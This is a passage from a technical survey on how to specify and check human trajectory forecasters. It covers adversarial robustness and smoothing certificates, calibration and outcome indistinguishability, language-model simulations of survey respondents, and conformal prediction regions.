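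Label robustness also assumes that the recorded future is still correct after the shift. This is reasonable if the shift represents a sensor error, because the pedestrian's actual movement hasn't changed, but less reasonable if it represents a real change in movement. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues point out in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) that a vehicle may be physically unable to reach its recorded future from the altered past.

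The researchers tested this on left turns in a driving simulator, where Trajectron++ had an error of 0.115 metres without an attack. Attacks that moved the recorded positions freely raised the error to 4.045 metres, but the altered tracks needed average accelerations of about 53 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. Attacks that altered the acceleration and steering within realistic limits raised it to 1.030 metres. When the researchers also required the driver's later path to stay feasible and close to the original, the error rose to only 0.250 metres. Some published attack results therefore greatly exaggerate how much another driver could distort a forecast, although they may still describe what a hacked sensor could do.

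### Checking robustness by sampling

Modern forecasters are too large for the exact solvers that Cheng and colleagues used on their small highway network. TrajPAC instead treats the forecaster as a black box. To check label robustness, it takes these steps:

1. It draws random tracks from the region around the recorded ones, runs the forecaster on each and measures the error of the output.
2. It fits a linear formula that estimates the error from the coordinates of the track. It chooses the coefficients that make the largest gap between the formula and any measured error as small as possible. This gap is λ.
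3. It computes the highest value that the formula takes anywhere in the region and adds λ.
4. If the total is below s, the verdict is yes. If the total is above s and some actual run of the forecaster exceeds s, the verdict is no. Otherwise it is unknown.

The third step is easy because the formula is linear. Its highest value is its value at the original track plus r times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For example, suppose the formula gives 0.60 metres at the original track, the absolute coefficients add up to 5, r is 0.03 metres and λ is 0.20 metres. The highest value is then 0.60 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.75 metres. Adding λ gives 0.95 metres, so the forecaster passes at s = 1 metre.

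The number of samples K must satisfy

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1),

where T is the number of observed steps and N is the number of neighbours. The result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With confidence of at least 1 − η, the formula is wrong by more than λ in at most a fraction ε of cases. With ε = η = 0.01 and T = 8, a lone pedestrian needs about 4,300 samples and a pedestrian with four neighbours about 17,100, because each extra person adds 16 coordinates. To reduce the cost, Zhang and colleagues first identify the most influential coordinates and then fit only those coefficients. Sampling can still be slow. The forecaster MID would need about 20 hours to produce 10,000 samples.

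A "case" here is a random track from the region paired with a random output of the forecaster. A yes verdict allows up to 1% of cases to exceed s, and these can cover a wide range of tracks. A lone pedestrian's track has 16 coordinates, and 0.75¹⁶ is about 0.01, so a block of tracks that spans three-quarters of the permitted range in every coordinate has about 1% of the region's volume. The forecaster could fail throughout such a block, and an attacker would look for one. The gap may be less serious in practice. When the researchers attacked two of the forecasters directly, they found no counterexample where the verdict was yes.

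A more serious difficulty is that TrajPAC draws the error in each coordinate independently, while a real tracker that is too far left at one moment is usually still too far left at the next. When Da Silva Martins and colleagues trained the forecaster VISTA with drifting errors instead of independent ones, its best-of-20 error on noisy tracks fell from 0.92 to 0.64 metres. A guarantee for 99% of independently shifted tracks may therefore not cover 99% of the tracks that a car's sensors produce.

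Zhang and colleagues checked four forecasters on 15 recorded pedestrians. They used r = 3 centimetres, with s = 1 metre for label robustness and s = 0.5 metres for pure robustness.

| Forecaster | Label robustness: yes / no / unknown | Pure robustness: yes / no / unknown | Best-of-20 ADE without shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 13 / 2 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 0.40 m |
| Trajectron++ | 9 / 4 / 2 | 12 / 1 / 2 | 0.43 m |
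| MID | 6 / 8 / 1 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 0.30 m |
| AgentFormer | 2 / 13 / 0 | 11 / 3 / 1 | 0.39 m |

MemoNet and AgentFormer have almost the same error on the original tracks but very different label verdicts, so the usual benchmark score is a poor guide to robustness. A model can also pass by only a small margin. For one pedestrian, the upper bound on MemoNet's error was 0.98 metres at r = 3 centimetres, just inside the limit, and 1.12 metres at r = 5 centimetres. At r = 10 centimetres, half the average localisation error that Saadatnejad and colleagues cite, sampling produced an actual error of 1.14 metres.

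These verdicts come from a weaker test than the definitions above, which cover every output. The experiments scored only the best output in each set of 20.

### Smoothing the forecaster

Another approach changes the forecaster to make it stable. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the track many times, runs the forecaster on each noisy copy and combines the outputs. If the original track shifts slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so the combined output cannot change much. One can use the amount of overlap to prove a limit on this change for every shift up to a certified radius R, including shifts chosen by an attacker.

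Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, applied this to pedestrians with two ways of combining the outputs. The first takes the median of each predicted coordinate. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then for every shift of total size R or less,

quantile Φ(−R/σ) ≤ smoothed prediction ≤ quantile Φ(R/σ).

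The quantiles are computed from the predictions for the noisy copies of the original track. For example, if R is 0.1 metres and σ is 0.2 metres, the smoothed prediction must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles.

The second way takes the mean. It requires a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each coordinate, so the researchers clamp the predictions to the range that they found in the training data. If the mean is m, the bounds are

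l + (u − l) × Φ(z ± R/σ), where z = Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)).

With limits of −10 and 10 metres, a mean of 0 and the same R and σ, these bounds are about −3.8 and 3.8 metres. They are wide because they allow for the worst possible distribution of predictions within the limits. Bahari and colleagues found that the median gave considerably narrower bounds and used it for their main results.

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. For the forecaster EqMotion, the error at the final predicted step rose from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The certified upper bound on this error averaged 2.07 metres. In 57% of test cases, at least one neighbour was inside the certified region, compared with a predicted collision rate of about 10%. A planner that avoided the whole region would therefore often brake unnecessarily.

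The radius R = 0.1 metres limits the combined size of all the changes to the track, so if the error is equal at all nine observed positions, each can move by only 0.1/√9 metres, or 3.3 centimetres. The certificate as implemented is also not quite a proof, because the theorem refers to exact percentiles, while the published code estimates them from 100 noisy copies without allowing for sampling error. The value reported as the 69th percentile could easily be the 64th or the 74th. Choosing a slightly wider range of percentiles would fix this.

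### Certified radii in TrajRS

*TRAJRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing to certify a yes-or-no verdict instead of a range of positions. It defines robustness in two ways. Like label robustness, "robustness for all possible predictions" requires every output to be within a distance s of the recorded future. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" requires this only of the best output.

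The smoothed verdict is "safe" if at least half of the noisy copies give a safe result. The algorithm counts the safe copies and computes a lower confidence bound p on the true proportion. The certified radius is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, with σ = 0.3 metres and p = 84%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so R is about 0.3 metres. At worst, a shift of that size would reduce the proportion of safe copies from 84% to 50%. The certificate therefore establishes only that at least half of the noisy copies of the shifted track would give safe results, not that every prediction from a shifted track is safe.

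For the first definition, Zhang and colleagues certified four forecasters on one pedestrian, with σ = 0.3 metres. They used 1,000 noisy copies, 1,000 outputs per copy and a 0.1% significance level. A copy counted as safe if the algorithm could establish with statistical confidence that at least 99% of its outputs were within s. A dash means the algorithm could not certify any radius.

| Forecaster | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
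|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | – | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | – | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

0.73 appears eight times because it is roughly the highest value the test can give. Even if all 1,000 copies are safe, the lower confidence bound is only 0.001^(1/1000), or about 99.3%. Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.46, so R cannot exceed 0.74 metres. A two-sided confidence interval gives 0.73. The table therefore does not show whether Trajectron++ is more stable than MID, since both reach this maximum.

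A radius of 0.73 metres is much more useful than one of 3 centimetres. Spread evenly over eight observed positions, it allows each to be wrong by 26 centimetres, which is comparable to real localisation error. However, the theorem applies this radius to everyone's tracks combined, while the definition gives each person a separate radius. If four neighbours' tracks are equally wrong too, each position can be wrong by only about 12 centimetres.

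### Whether smoothing stops real attacks

A certificate can be valid but too loose to be useful, so it also helps to measure how smoothed forecasters perform under attack. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested two vehicle forecasters with physically feasible attacks but did not compute certificates.

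The largest gains were for Trajectron++ at German roundabouts, where an attack of up to 0.25 metres raised its error from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. Smoothing the recorded positions with σ = 0.25 metres reduced the error under attack to 1.405 metres. Adding noise to the acceleration and steering instead, and also training with this noise, reduced it to 0.487 metres.

In that setting, smoothing raised the error without an attack from 0.116 to 0.341 metres in the first version and to 0.376 metres in the second. Adding more noise to the acceleration and steering, without the extra training, doubled the error under attack to 10.604 metres. For ADAPT, smoothing the positions made predictions at the roundabouts worse with and without attacks, while adding a little noise to the controls improved them in both cases. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model, so an engineer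 would have to test smoothing on each forecaster before relying on it.

Averaging also causes a problem when there are two modes. As printed, their formula averages 20 separate runs of the forecaster. If each run independently predicts that the pedestrian at the kerb will either cross or wait, her average position again falls between the two modes. Using the same random draws in every run would probably reduce this problem.

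### Stability at the kerb

The kerb example, where the ADE between crossing and waiting is 3.12 metres, shows how much the choice of s matters. Whatever the pedestrian does, some outputs of the correct forecaster are more than 3 metres from what happened. The table compares the correct forecaster with one that ignores its input and always predicts waiting. The comparison leaves out scatter within each mode.

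| Requirement | Correct 30/70 forecaster | Forecaster that always predicts waiting | Needs the recorded future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label robustness, s = 1, 2 or 3 m | Fails for everyone | Passes for the 70% who wait | Yes |
| Label robustness, s = 4 m | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Pure robustness, s = 0.5 m | Passes if a shift changes only the probabilities | Passes | No |

No value of s makes label robustness accept the correct forecaster and reject one that predicts that nobody crosses. Below 3.12 metres, it rejects the correct forecaster and often accepts the other. Above 3.12 metres, it accepts both. TrajRS's definition for all possible predictions has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters with diverse outputs need a much larger s, and they introduced the definition for the optimal prediction partly for this reason.

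Scoring only the best of 20 outputs helps the correct forecaster, but it brings back the weakness of best-of-20 benchmarks. Suppose that the pedestrian crosses, the correct forecaster gives crossing a 30% probability, and TrajPAC draws 12,000 sets of 20 outputs. The probability that a set contains no crossing is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so about ten sets will contain none. Each of these is a counterexample at s = 1 metre, so the correct forecaster fails. A forecaster that wrongly gives crossing 50% would almost certainly produce no such set and would pass whether she crossed or waited.

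Median smoothing has a different problem. With R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 metres, its bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles of her distance from the kerb. If the forecaster draws one path for each noisy copy and 30% of the paths cross, both percentiles are zero. The smoothed forecast is then certified to keep her exactly at the kerb, although 30% of people step out. Bahari and colleagues state that smoothing bounds the model's output but does not guarantee that the region contains the person, as conformal prediction aims to do. They also note that as σ grows without limit, the smoothed forecaster gives the same prediction for every input and has the tightest possible bounds.

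Several of these certificates also cannot be computed while the car is driving, because they depend on the recorded future. Label robustness and both TrajRS definitions compare predictions with it, as does the version of Bahari and colleagues' method for forecasters with several outputs, which certifies the output closest to what happened. Engineers can use these certificates to compare forecasters on old recordings, but a car cannot use them to decide whether to trust its current forecast. Pure robustness and the single-output median bounds do not require the recorded future. Bahari and colleagues computed the median bounds in under 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

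### What defenders of stability can reply

Defenders can reasonably say that stability shouldn't be the only requirement. A forecaster that always predicts waiting is stable, but it would fail any good test of its probabilities. Once a forecaster has passed such a test, stability extends the result to similar inputs that nobody tested. Suppose its 30% prediction is right for a certain kind of track, and a proof shows that the prediction changes by at most 5 percentage points when the track shifts by 3 centimetres. The prediction for the shifted track is then nearly right too, provided that people's behaviour doesn't change much either.

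A small change in the input can justify a large change in the prediction. A pedestrian who leans 5 centimetres towards the road may be about to step out, and the forecast should reflect that. However, if the tracker is often wrong by 20 centimetres, a 5-centimetre lean is indistinguishable from noise, and a sudden jump to an 80% predicted chance of stepping out would usually be a mistake. Engineers should therefore measure their tracker's typical error and require stable predictions only for input changes up to that size.

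Tracking errors are often larger in crowds or when something blocks the view, so signs of poor tracking are useful to the forecaster. Da Silva Martins and colleagues therefore pass it the tracker's uncertainty, so it can widen its prediction when the track is unreliable. A specification could require this as well as limiting how far the prediction moves.

The best reply to the kerb example is to require stable probabilities instead of stable trajectories. Bahari and colleagues' mean formula suits this well, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clamping. Suppose the forecaster predicts a 30% chance of crossing, averaged over the noisy copies. With R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 metres, the formula guarantees that the smoothed probability stays between 15% and 49% for every permitted shift. With σ = 0.4 metres, the range narrows to between 22% and 39%.

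This certificate does not require the recorded future, and it does not penalise a forecaster for having two modes. It would also catch a jump from 30% to 90%, which pure robustness allows. But a forecaster that wrongly assigns a 60% probability to crossing would get an equally valid certificate, with a range of 40% to 77% at σ = 0.2 metres. To reject that forecaster, an analyst has to compare its probabilities with what people do.

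## Matching the distribution of human responses

To reject a forecaster whose probabilities are stable but wrong, an engineer can make the response distribution itself the specification. For every situation x, the forecaster's distribution has to be close to the distribution of what people would do in x:

distance(predicted distribution for x, response distribution for x) ≤ δ.

The case for this requirement is strong. The requirement accepts a forecaster that correctly gives crossing 30% and waiting 70%, and rejects forecasters that always predict waiting or give crossing 60%. It also makes a forecast useful for decisions that its designers never considered. Suppose a car incurs a loss of 1 for slowing down and a loss of 5 for failing to slow down for someone who steps out. It should then slow down whenever the probability of crossing is above 20%. A car with different losses would have a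 different threshold, but it could use the same correct 30% forecast. If distance is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, then a forecast within δ of the true distribution gives the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1 to within δ.

As before, nobody can check this for one pedestrian at one moment. Watching her again doesn't help much, because by then the traffic has moved and she has seen the car. Any check has to pool different people and moments, and the result depends on which ones it pools.

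### What the probability of a single act could mean

The pedestrian may not have a "true probability" of crossing. *On Individual Risk* (2014), by the statistician Philip Dawid, surveys many interpretations of probability, including frequencies, personal beliefs and physical propensities, and finds none that settles what an individual's risk is.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) discusses two interpretations of an individual's probability, such as the probability that a pedestrian will cross. The first is the fraction of people of the same type who cross. This works when the forecaster knows only a few coarse facts about each person. But a track of eight positions recorded to the centimetre is practically unique, so nobody else is of exactly the same type. The second interpretation is that nature assigns each person a probability and then draws the outcome.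 This probability is well defined, but observers cannot recover it. They cannot even tell from the outcomes whether all the probabilities are 0 or 1, which would mean that chance plays no part.

Estimating a pedestrian's chance of crossing from the crossing rate of a broader group raises the reference class problem. She may belong to several groups, such as people looking at the traffic, people carrying umbrellas and people standing near a school, each with its own crossing rate. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews the same difficulty in medicine, where valid models that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. The usual response is to require that scores match frequencies within a group, but *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that such a match implies nothing about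 what a score means for a particular member.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that there is no real problem, because different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, and users can choose a method that promises calibration on the sets they care about. This seems right for writing specifications, because an engineer only has to list the groups in which predicted and observed frequencies must agree, not find the pedestrian's one true probability. That list becomes part of the specification, and someone has to justify the choice of groups.

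Disagreements between forecasters make the choice of groups less arbitrary. Suppose one forecaster gives certain people a 50% chance of crossing and another gives the same people 10%. Those people form a group whose crossing rate cannot match both forecasts, so enough recordings will show that at least one forecaster is wrong about them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses this idea to correct conflicting models until they nearly agree.

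### Scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happened. It is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier penalty from the first kerb table, (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of crossing and o is 1 if the person crosses and 0 if not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

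q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from the randomness of people's behaviour, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is zero only if p = q.

The absolute error |p − o| is similar but not proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is lowest at p = 0 when q = 0.3. Averaging the displacement error over all samples has the same flaw, so it gave a better score to the forecaster that ruled out crossing.

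The negative log-likelihood is proper too, and it also works for distributions over positions. It can rank models differently from the field's usual benchmark, the best-of-20 error. On standard pedestrian recordings, Zhang and Alanwar report a best-of-20 error of 0.20 metres for their output layer and 0.32 metres for a mixture of eight Gaussians with the same encoder, but the mixture had the better negative log-likelihood. They attribute this to the hard limits their model places on one part of its uncertainty, and emphasise the displacement errors instead. Someone who mainly wanted accurate probabilities would have reason to prefer the mixture.

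Proper scores are good for ranking forecasters but cannot certify one, because nobody knows how much of the penalty is unavoidable. Suppose half the people at the kerb are looking at the traffic and cross with probability 0.5, while the other half cross with probability 0.1. A forecaster that predicts 0.3 for everyone has an expected Brier score of 0.21, the same as a perfect forecaster would get if everyone really had a 30% chance of crossing. A forecaster that uses gaze would score 0.17, but until somebody builds it, 0.21 may look like the best possible score.

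### Calibration and families of tests

A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability v, a fraction v of the people to whom it assigns v cross. The forecaster that assigns 0.3 to everyone is calibrated here, but its forecast is 20 percentage points too low for everyone who is looking at the traffic and 20 points too high for everyone else.

Multicalibration fixes this by requiring calibration within every group in a stated collection. The forecaster fails this requirement if the collection includes people who are looking at the traffic.

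Dwork and colleagues generalise the idea from groups to tests. A test takes a person and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. An auditor runs it on real outcomes, and then on outcomes drawn at random from the forecaster's probabilities. The forecaster satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test A in a stated family,

|Pr[A(person, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(person, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

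The table shows the results of four tests on the forecaster that predicts 0.3 for everyone, assuming that 10% of people wear red coats and that wearing one is unrelated to gaze or crossing.

| The test returns 1 if the person | Real outcomes | Simulated outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosses | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| wears a red coat and crosses | 3% | 3% | 0 points |
| is looking at the traffic and crosses | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
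| is not looking and crosses | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

With ε at 5 points, the forecaster fails the gaze tests, and 100 recorded pedestrians are enough to show this. About 50 of them will be looking at the traffic. The forecaster's predictions imply that about 15 of those 50 will cross, give or take 3, but about 25 will.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for the auditor:

1. The test uses only the person and the outcome.
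2. It also uses the forecaster's prediction for that person.
3. It can also run the forecaster on other inputs, such as the same track shifted by 3 centimetres.
4. It can read the forecaster's code.

"Outcome Indistinguishability" proves that level 2 is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Level 1 matches a weaker condition, that the average prediction is right in each group. For example, suppose half of the people who are looking cross, whatever the colour of their coat, but a forecaster gives 70% to those in dark coats and 30% to those in light ones. If the two colours are equally common, the average forecast of 50% is correct, and a level 1 test that uses only gaze doesn't detect the error. A level 2 test can detect it by picking out the people with a 70% forecast, of whom only half cross.

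The proof that such forecasters exist also gives a method for building one. The method starts with any forecaster, looks for a test with a gap above ε, and adjusts the predictions to reduce that gap. At the kerb, this would move the predictions for people looking at the traffic from 30% towards 50%. Every adjustment brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the process must stop. At levels 1 and 2, the size of the resulting forecaster grows in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε², however complicated human behaviour is. At level 3, the forecaster can be vastly larger. Dwork and colleagues show that this is unavoidable under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a standard counting problem. They conclude that auditors should be able to query an algorithm and not just read its past predictions, because queries allow much stronger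 tests.

Engineers can check this specification with an ordinary amount of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 9,800 independently sampled pedestrians are enough to measure the gaps for 1,000 fixed tests to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence. A million tests would need only about 15,300 pedestrians. The result applies to the population that supplied the recordings.

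A forecaster can pass every test and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the people looking at the traffic cross if they are late and wait if they aren't, and nothing in the recordings shows who is late. Each person's true probability of crossing is then 0 or 1, but a forecast of 50% passes every test. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would detect. That seems tolerable for a car, which couldn't have used the hidden fact anyway. In practice, a short list of tests is more dangerous. If nobody includes a gaze test, a forecaster that assigns everyone a probability of 0.3 passes, even if the car's cameras record faces.

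### Calibrated pedestrian forecasters

Current work on trajectory forecasting usually aims for a much weaker property, calibration over all pedestrians together. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) studies forecasters that output a two-dimensional Gaussian for each future position. If these Gaussians are right, the squared distance of the true position from the mean, measured in units of the Gaussian's spread, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The regions within one, two and three standard deviations of the mean then contain 39%, 86% and 99% of the true positions. The training loss penalises both departures from the chi-squared distribution and the error of the predicted mean.

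They retrained four existing forecasters on each of four sets of pedestrian recordings. They measured miscalibration as the gap between the intended and actual share of positions inside a region, averaged over 100 confidence levels. Miscalibration fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. For the forecaster Social-LSTM, it fell from 12 to 7 percentage points on average, and the mean displacement error fell from 0.95 to 0.77 metres. On the recordings known as ETH, Social-LSTM's two-standard-deviation regions had contained 67% of positions instead of the intended 86%, and the new loss raised this to about 78%. But accuracy sometimes got worse. The error of another forecaster, DSTIGCN, rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres on ETH, a small dataset on which the models overfitted.

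Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute the original miscalibration to training with the negative log-likelihood, which they say rewards a model for pushing the squared distances towards zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because the negative log-likelihood is a proper score. When all the predicted regions are rescaled by the common factor that minimises it, the average squared distance on the training data is exactly 2, which is the mean of the chi-squared distribution. Overfitting is a likelier cause, as is the assumption that people's future positions are Gaussian.

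The Gaussian assumption is badly wrong at the kerb, and a coarse calibration check could miss the error. A single Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is centred 1.7 metres into the road, with a standard deviation of 2.6 metres. The region within one standard deviation of the mean runs from 0.9 metres behind the kerb to 4.4 metres into the road. It contains the 70% of people who wait, close to the 68% expected for a one-dimensional Gaussian. A finer check catches the error, because the region that should contain 40% of people runs from 0.3 to 3.1 metres into the road and contains nobody. Averaging over 100 probability levels, as Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues do, is therefore a sensible precaution. They leave mixtures of Gaussians for future work.

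Calibration also worsens when a model is tested in a new place. When the researchers trained DSTIGCN on three sets of recordings and tested it on the fourth, its average miscalibration was 15 points with the new loss and 20 with the old one. When the training and test data came from the same recordings, the figures were 6 and 11. Testing in a new place therefore added about 9 points of miscalibration, more than the 5 or so that the new loss removed. The benefits for planning were also mixed. A simulated robot that used the forecasts reached its goal more often in 10 of the 16 comparisons and less often in five.

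### Language models that simulate people

Survey researchers, unlike traffic engineers, can ask the same person the same question twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person had a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, completed surveys, played economic games for real money and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then predicted each person's answers from information about that person. The table shows how often various predictions matched the person's original answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

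| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

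Demographics barely improved accuracy over guessing the most common answer, whereas interviews improved it a lot. The study also reports normalised scores, which divide accuracy by the person's own consistency, so 72.8% becomes 92%. An earlier version became known for a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out was also normalised.

People's inconsistency limits any such score, but the limit can be higher than 79.5%, the rate at which their own two answers agree. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, but a simulation that always says "yes" matches her 80% of the time. More generally, if people's two answers are independent draws from the same distribution, the best possible simulation would score somewhere between 79.5% and 89%. A normalised score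 of 100% would therefore not show that a simulation was perfect. Real answers aren't quite independent, since people may remember what they said or change their minds.

A simulation that always answers "yes" gets the response distribution wrong for a person who sometimes answers "no". Accuracy in matching single answers is not a proper scoring rule, and a simulator that maximises it will make people look more uniform than they are. Park and colleagues therefore also measured distortions across the whole sample. The standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of the real one when the simulator was given only demographics, and 87% when it was given interviews and surveys. Simulated experiments also exaggerated treatment effects, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographics and 4.9 with interviews and surveys.

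The simulations did much worse on the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations given interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the sample mean for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The interviews and surveys apparently did not help predict what people did with money.

Respondents' inconsistency also complicates comparisons between groups. When the simulator had the richest information, its survey accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups, and the groups' consistency differed by the same amount. A specification requiring equal accuracy for every group could penalise a simulator for respondents' inconsistency. Multicalibration avoids this because a simulator can still assign correct probabilities to the answers of an unpredictable group.

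Other simulations fail within groups. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

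In *Centaur* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced a model of the same name that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and tested it on people left out of the training data. The ground truth is the choices people made, and the score is their negative log-likelihood under the model.

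*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines one of these experiments, the two-step task, in which people choose between options whose chances of reward keep changing. Centaur's average score there is 0.51, equivalent to giving the option the person chose a probability of about 60%. Nobody knows how close this is to the best possible score, since the task has no objectively correct answers and no direct human baseline. The paper had to use a reinforcement-learning model fitted to human choices as the baseline instead. Centaur does better on a test of the whole distribution. When it performs the task by itself, its simulated participants divide into those who plan ahead and those who repeat whatever was rewarded, in much the same proportions as real participants.

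*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it offers no mechanisms. This is a serious objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind. The objection matters less for a specification that concerns only what people do, but there is little reason to trust a model in new kinds of situation if it doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give up on individuals and take the average answer of a whole population as the ground truth. Suppose that 40% of people would say "yes" to a question, but a language model simulates people who say "yes" 60% of the time. A thousand simulated answers give a narrow confidence interval around 60%, which misses the truth. Twenty give an interval wide enough to include 40%. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the number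 of simulated answers, k, as something to choose from data:

1. They collect questions that real people have already answered and simulate answers to each.
2. For each value of k, they compute an interval from the first k simulated answers, widened by a fixed factor, and count how often it misses the average of the real answers.
3. They keep the largest k for which the misses stay below a set limit, both at k and at every smaller number.
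4. They use k simulated answers for each new question.

After a correction for the widening, k estimates how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's simulated ones. On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was as informative as about 58 people. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and simulating more answers wouldn't make GPT-4o more precise than that. On school mathematics questions, every model was only as informative as about 20 pupils or fewer. All eight models are older than the one Park and colleagues used, so current models may do better.

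The method comes with a theorem that holds for any language model, however bad. If the average real answer is equally likely to fall above or below the true average, the interval contains the truth for at least a fraction 1 − α − √(2/m) of new questions, where α is the target error rate and m is the number of questions used to choose k. With α = 5% and the 231 opinion questions that Huang and colleagues used to choose k in each trial, the guarantee is about 86%, although the measured error rates were close to the target or lower. The guarantee is an average over questions drawn from the same source, so the intervals could still miss on most questions about one topic.

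## Guaranteeing that prediction regions cover what people do

Huang and colleagues could safely use a poor language model because they set the width of their intervals from real people's answers. Conformal prediction applies a similar idea to individual forecasts. It measures a forecaster's errors on people outside the training data, then draws a region around each new forecast that is large enough to allow for most errors of that kind. The specification concerns coverage, the probability that a prediction region contains what the person actually does:

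Pr(the person is inside the region) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted failure probability, often 5%.

There is a strong case for this specification. A coverage guarantee is about where people go, whereas a robustness certificate for a network would remain valid even if people behaved nothing like the network's predictions. The guarantee doesn't require a correct model of people or access to the forecaster's code. It also doesn't require knowing a pedestrian's true probability of crossing, because a recording shows whether she was inside the region. A bad forecaster gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger regions.

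### How split conformal prediction works

The survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, concentrates on the split version of the method, which has five steps:

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set of K trajectories, and train the forecaster only on the first.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a prediction is bad. For a pedestrian, this could be the distance between her predicted and actual positions after 4.8 seconds.
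3. Compute the score for every calibration trajectory and sort the results.
4. Let C be the p-th smallest score, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
5. For a new pedestrian, draw a disc of radius C around the predicted position.

With 99 calibration trajectories and δ = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, every new pedestrian gets a disc with a radius of 1.8 metres.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. The new pedestrian's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors, made up of hers and the K calibration errors (ties can only raise the probability that she is inside the disc). Her error is therefore among the p smallest with probability at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because of how p was chosen. In that case, it cannot exceed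 the p-th smallest calibration error, so she is inside the disc. In the example, this happens with probability 95/100.

The proof assumes nothing about the forecaster except that its training did not use the calibration data. If there are no ties, coverage is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), so C is hardly larger than necessary for the chosen score. The method needs p ≤ K, which means K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. For δ = 5%, that is at least 19 trajectories, and with exactly 19, C is the largest error. With fewer, the only valid region is the whole plane.

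The proof requires the 19 trajectories to be exchangeable with the new case. Two thousand pedestrians at one junction are not exchangeable with a pedestrian at another junction, where the road may be wider or the traffic faster. For a car that will visit new junctions, one pedestrian from each of 19 randomly chosen junctions would support the proof better.

### What the 95% refers to

The probability in the theorem is over both the choice of calibration trajectories and the new pedestrian. An engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same radius for thousands of pedestrians. The coverage for those pedestrians depends on which trajectories were in the calibration set, and can be below 95%.

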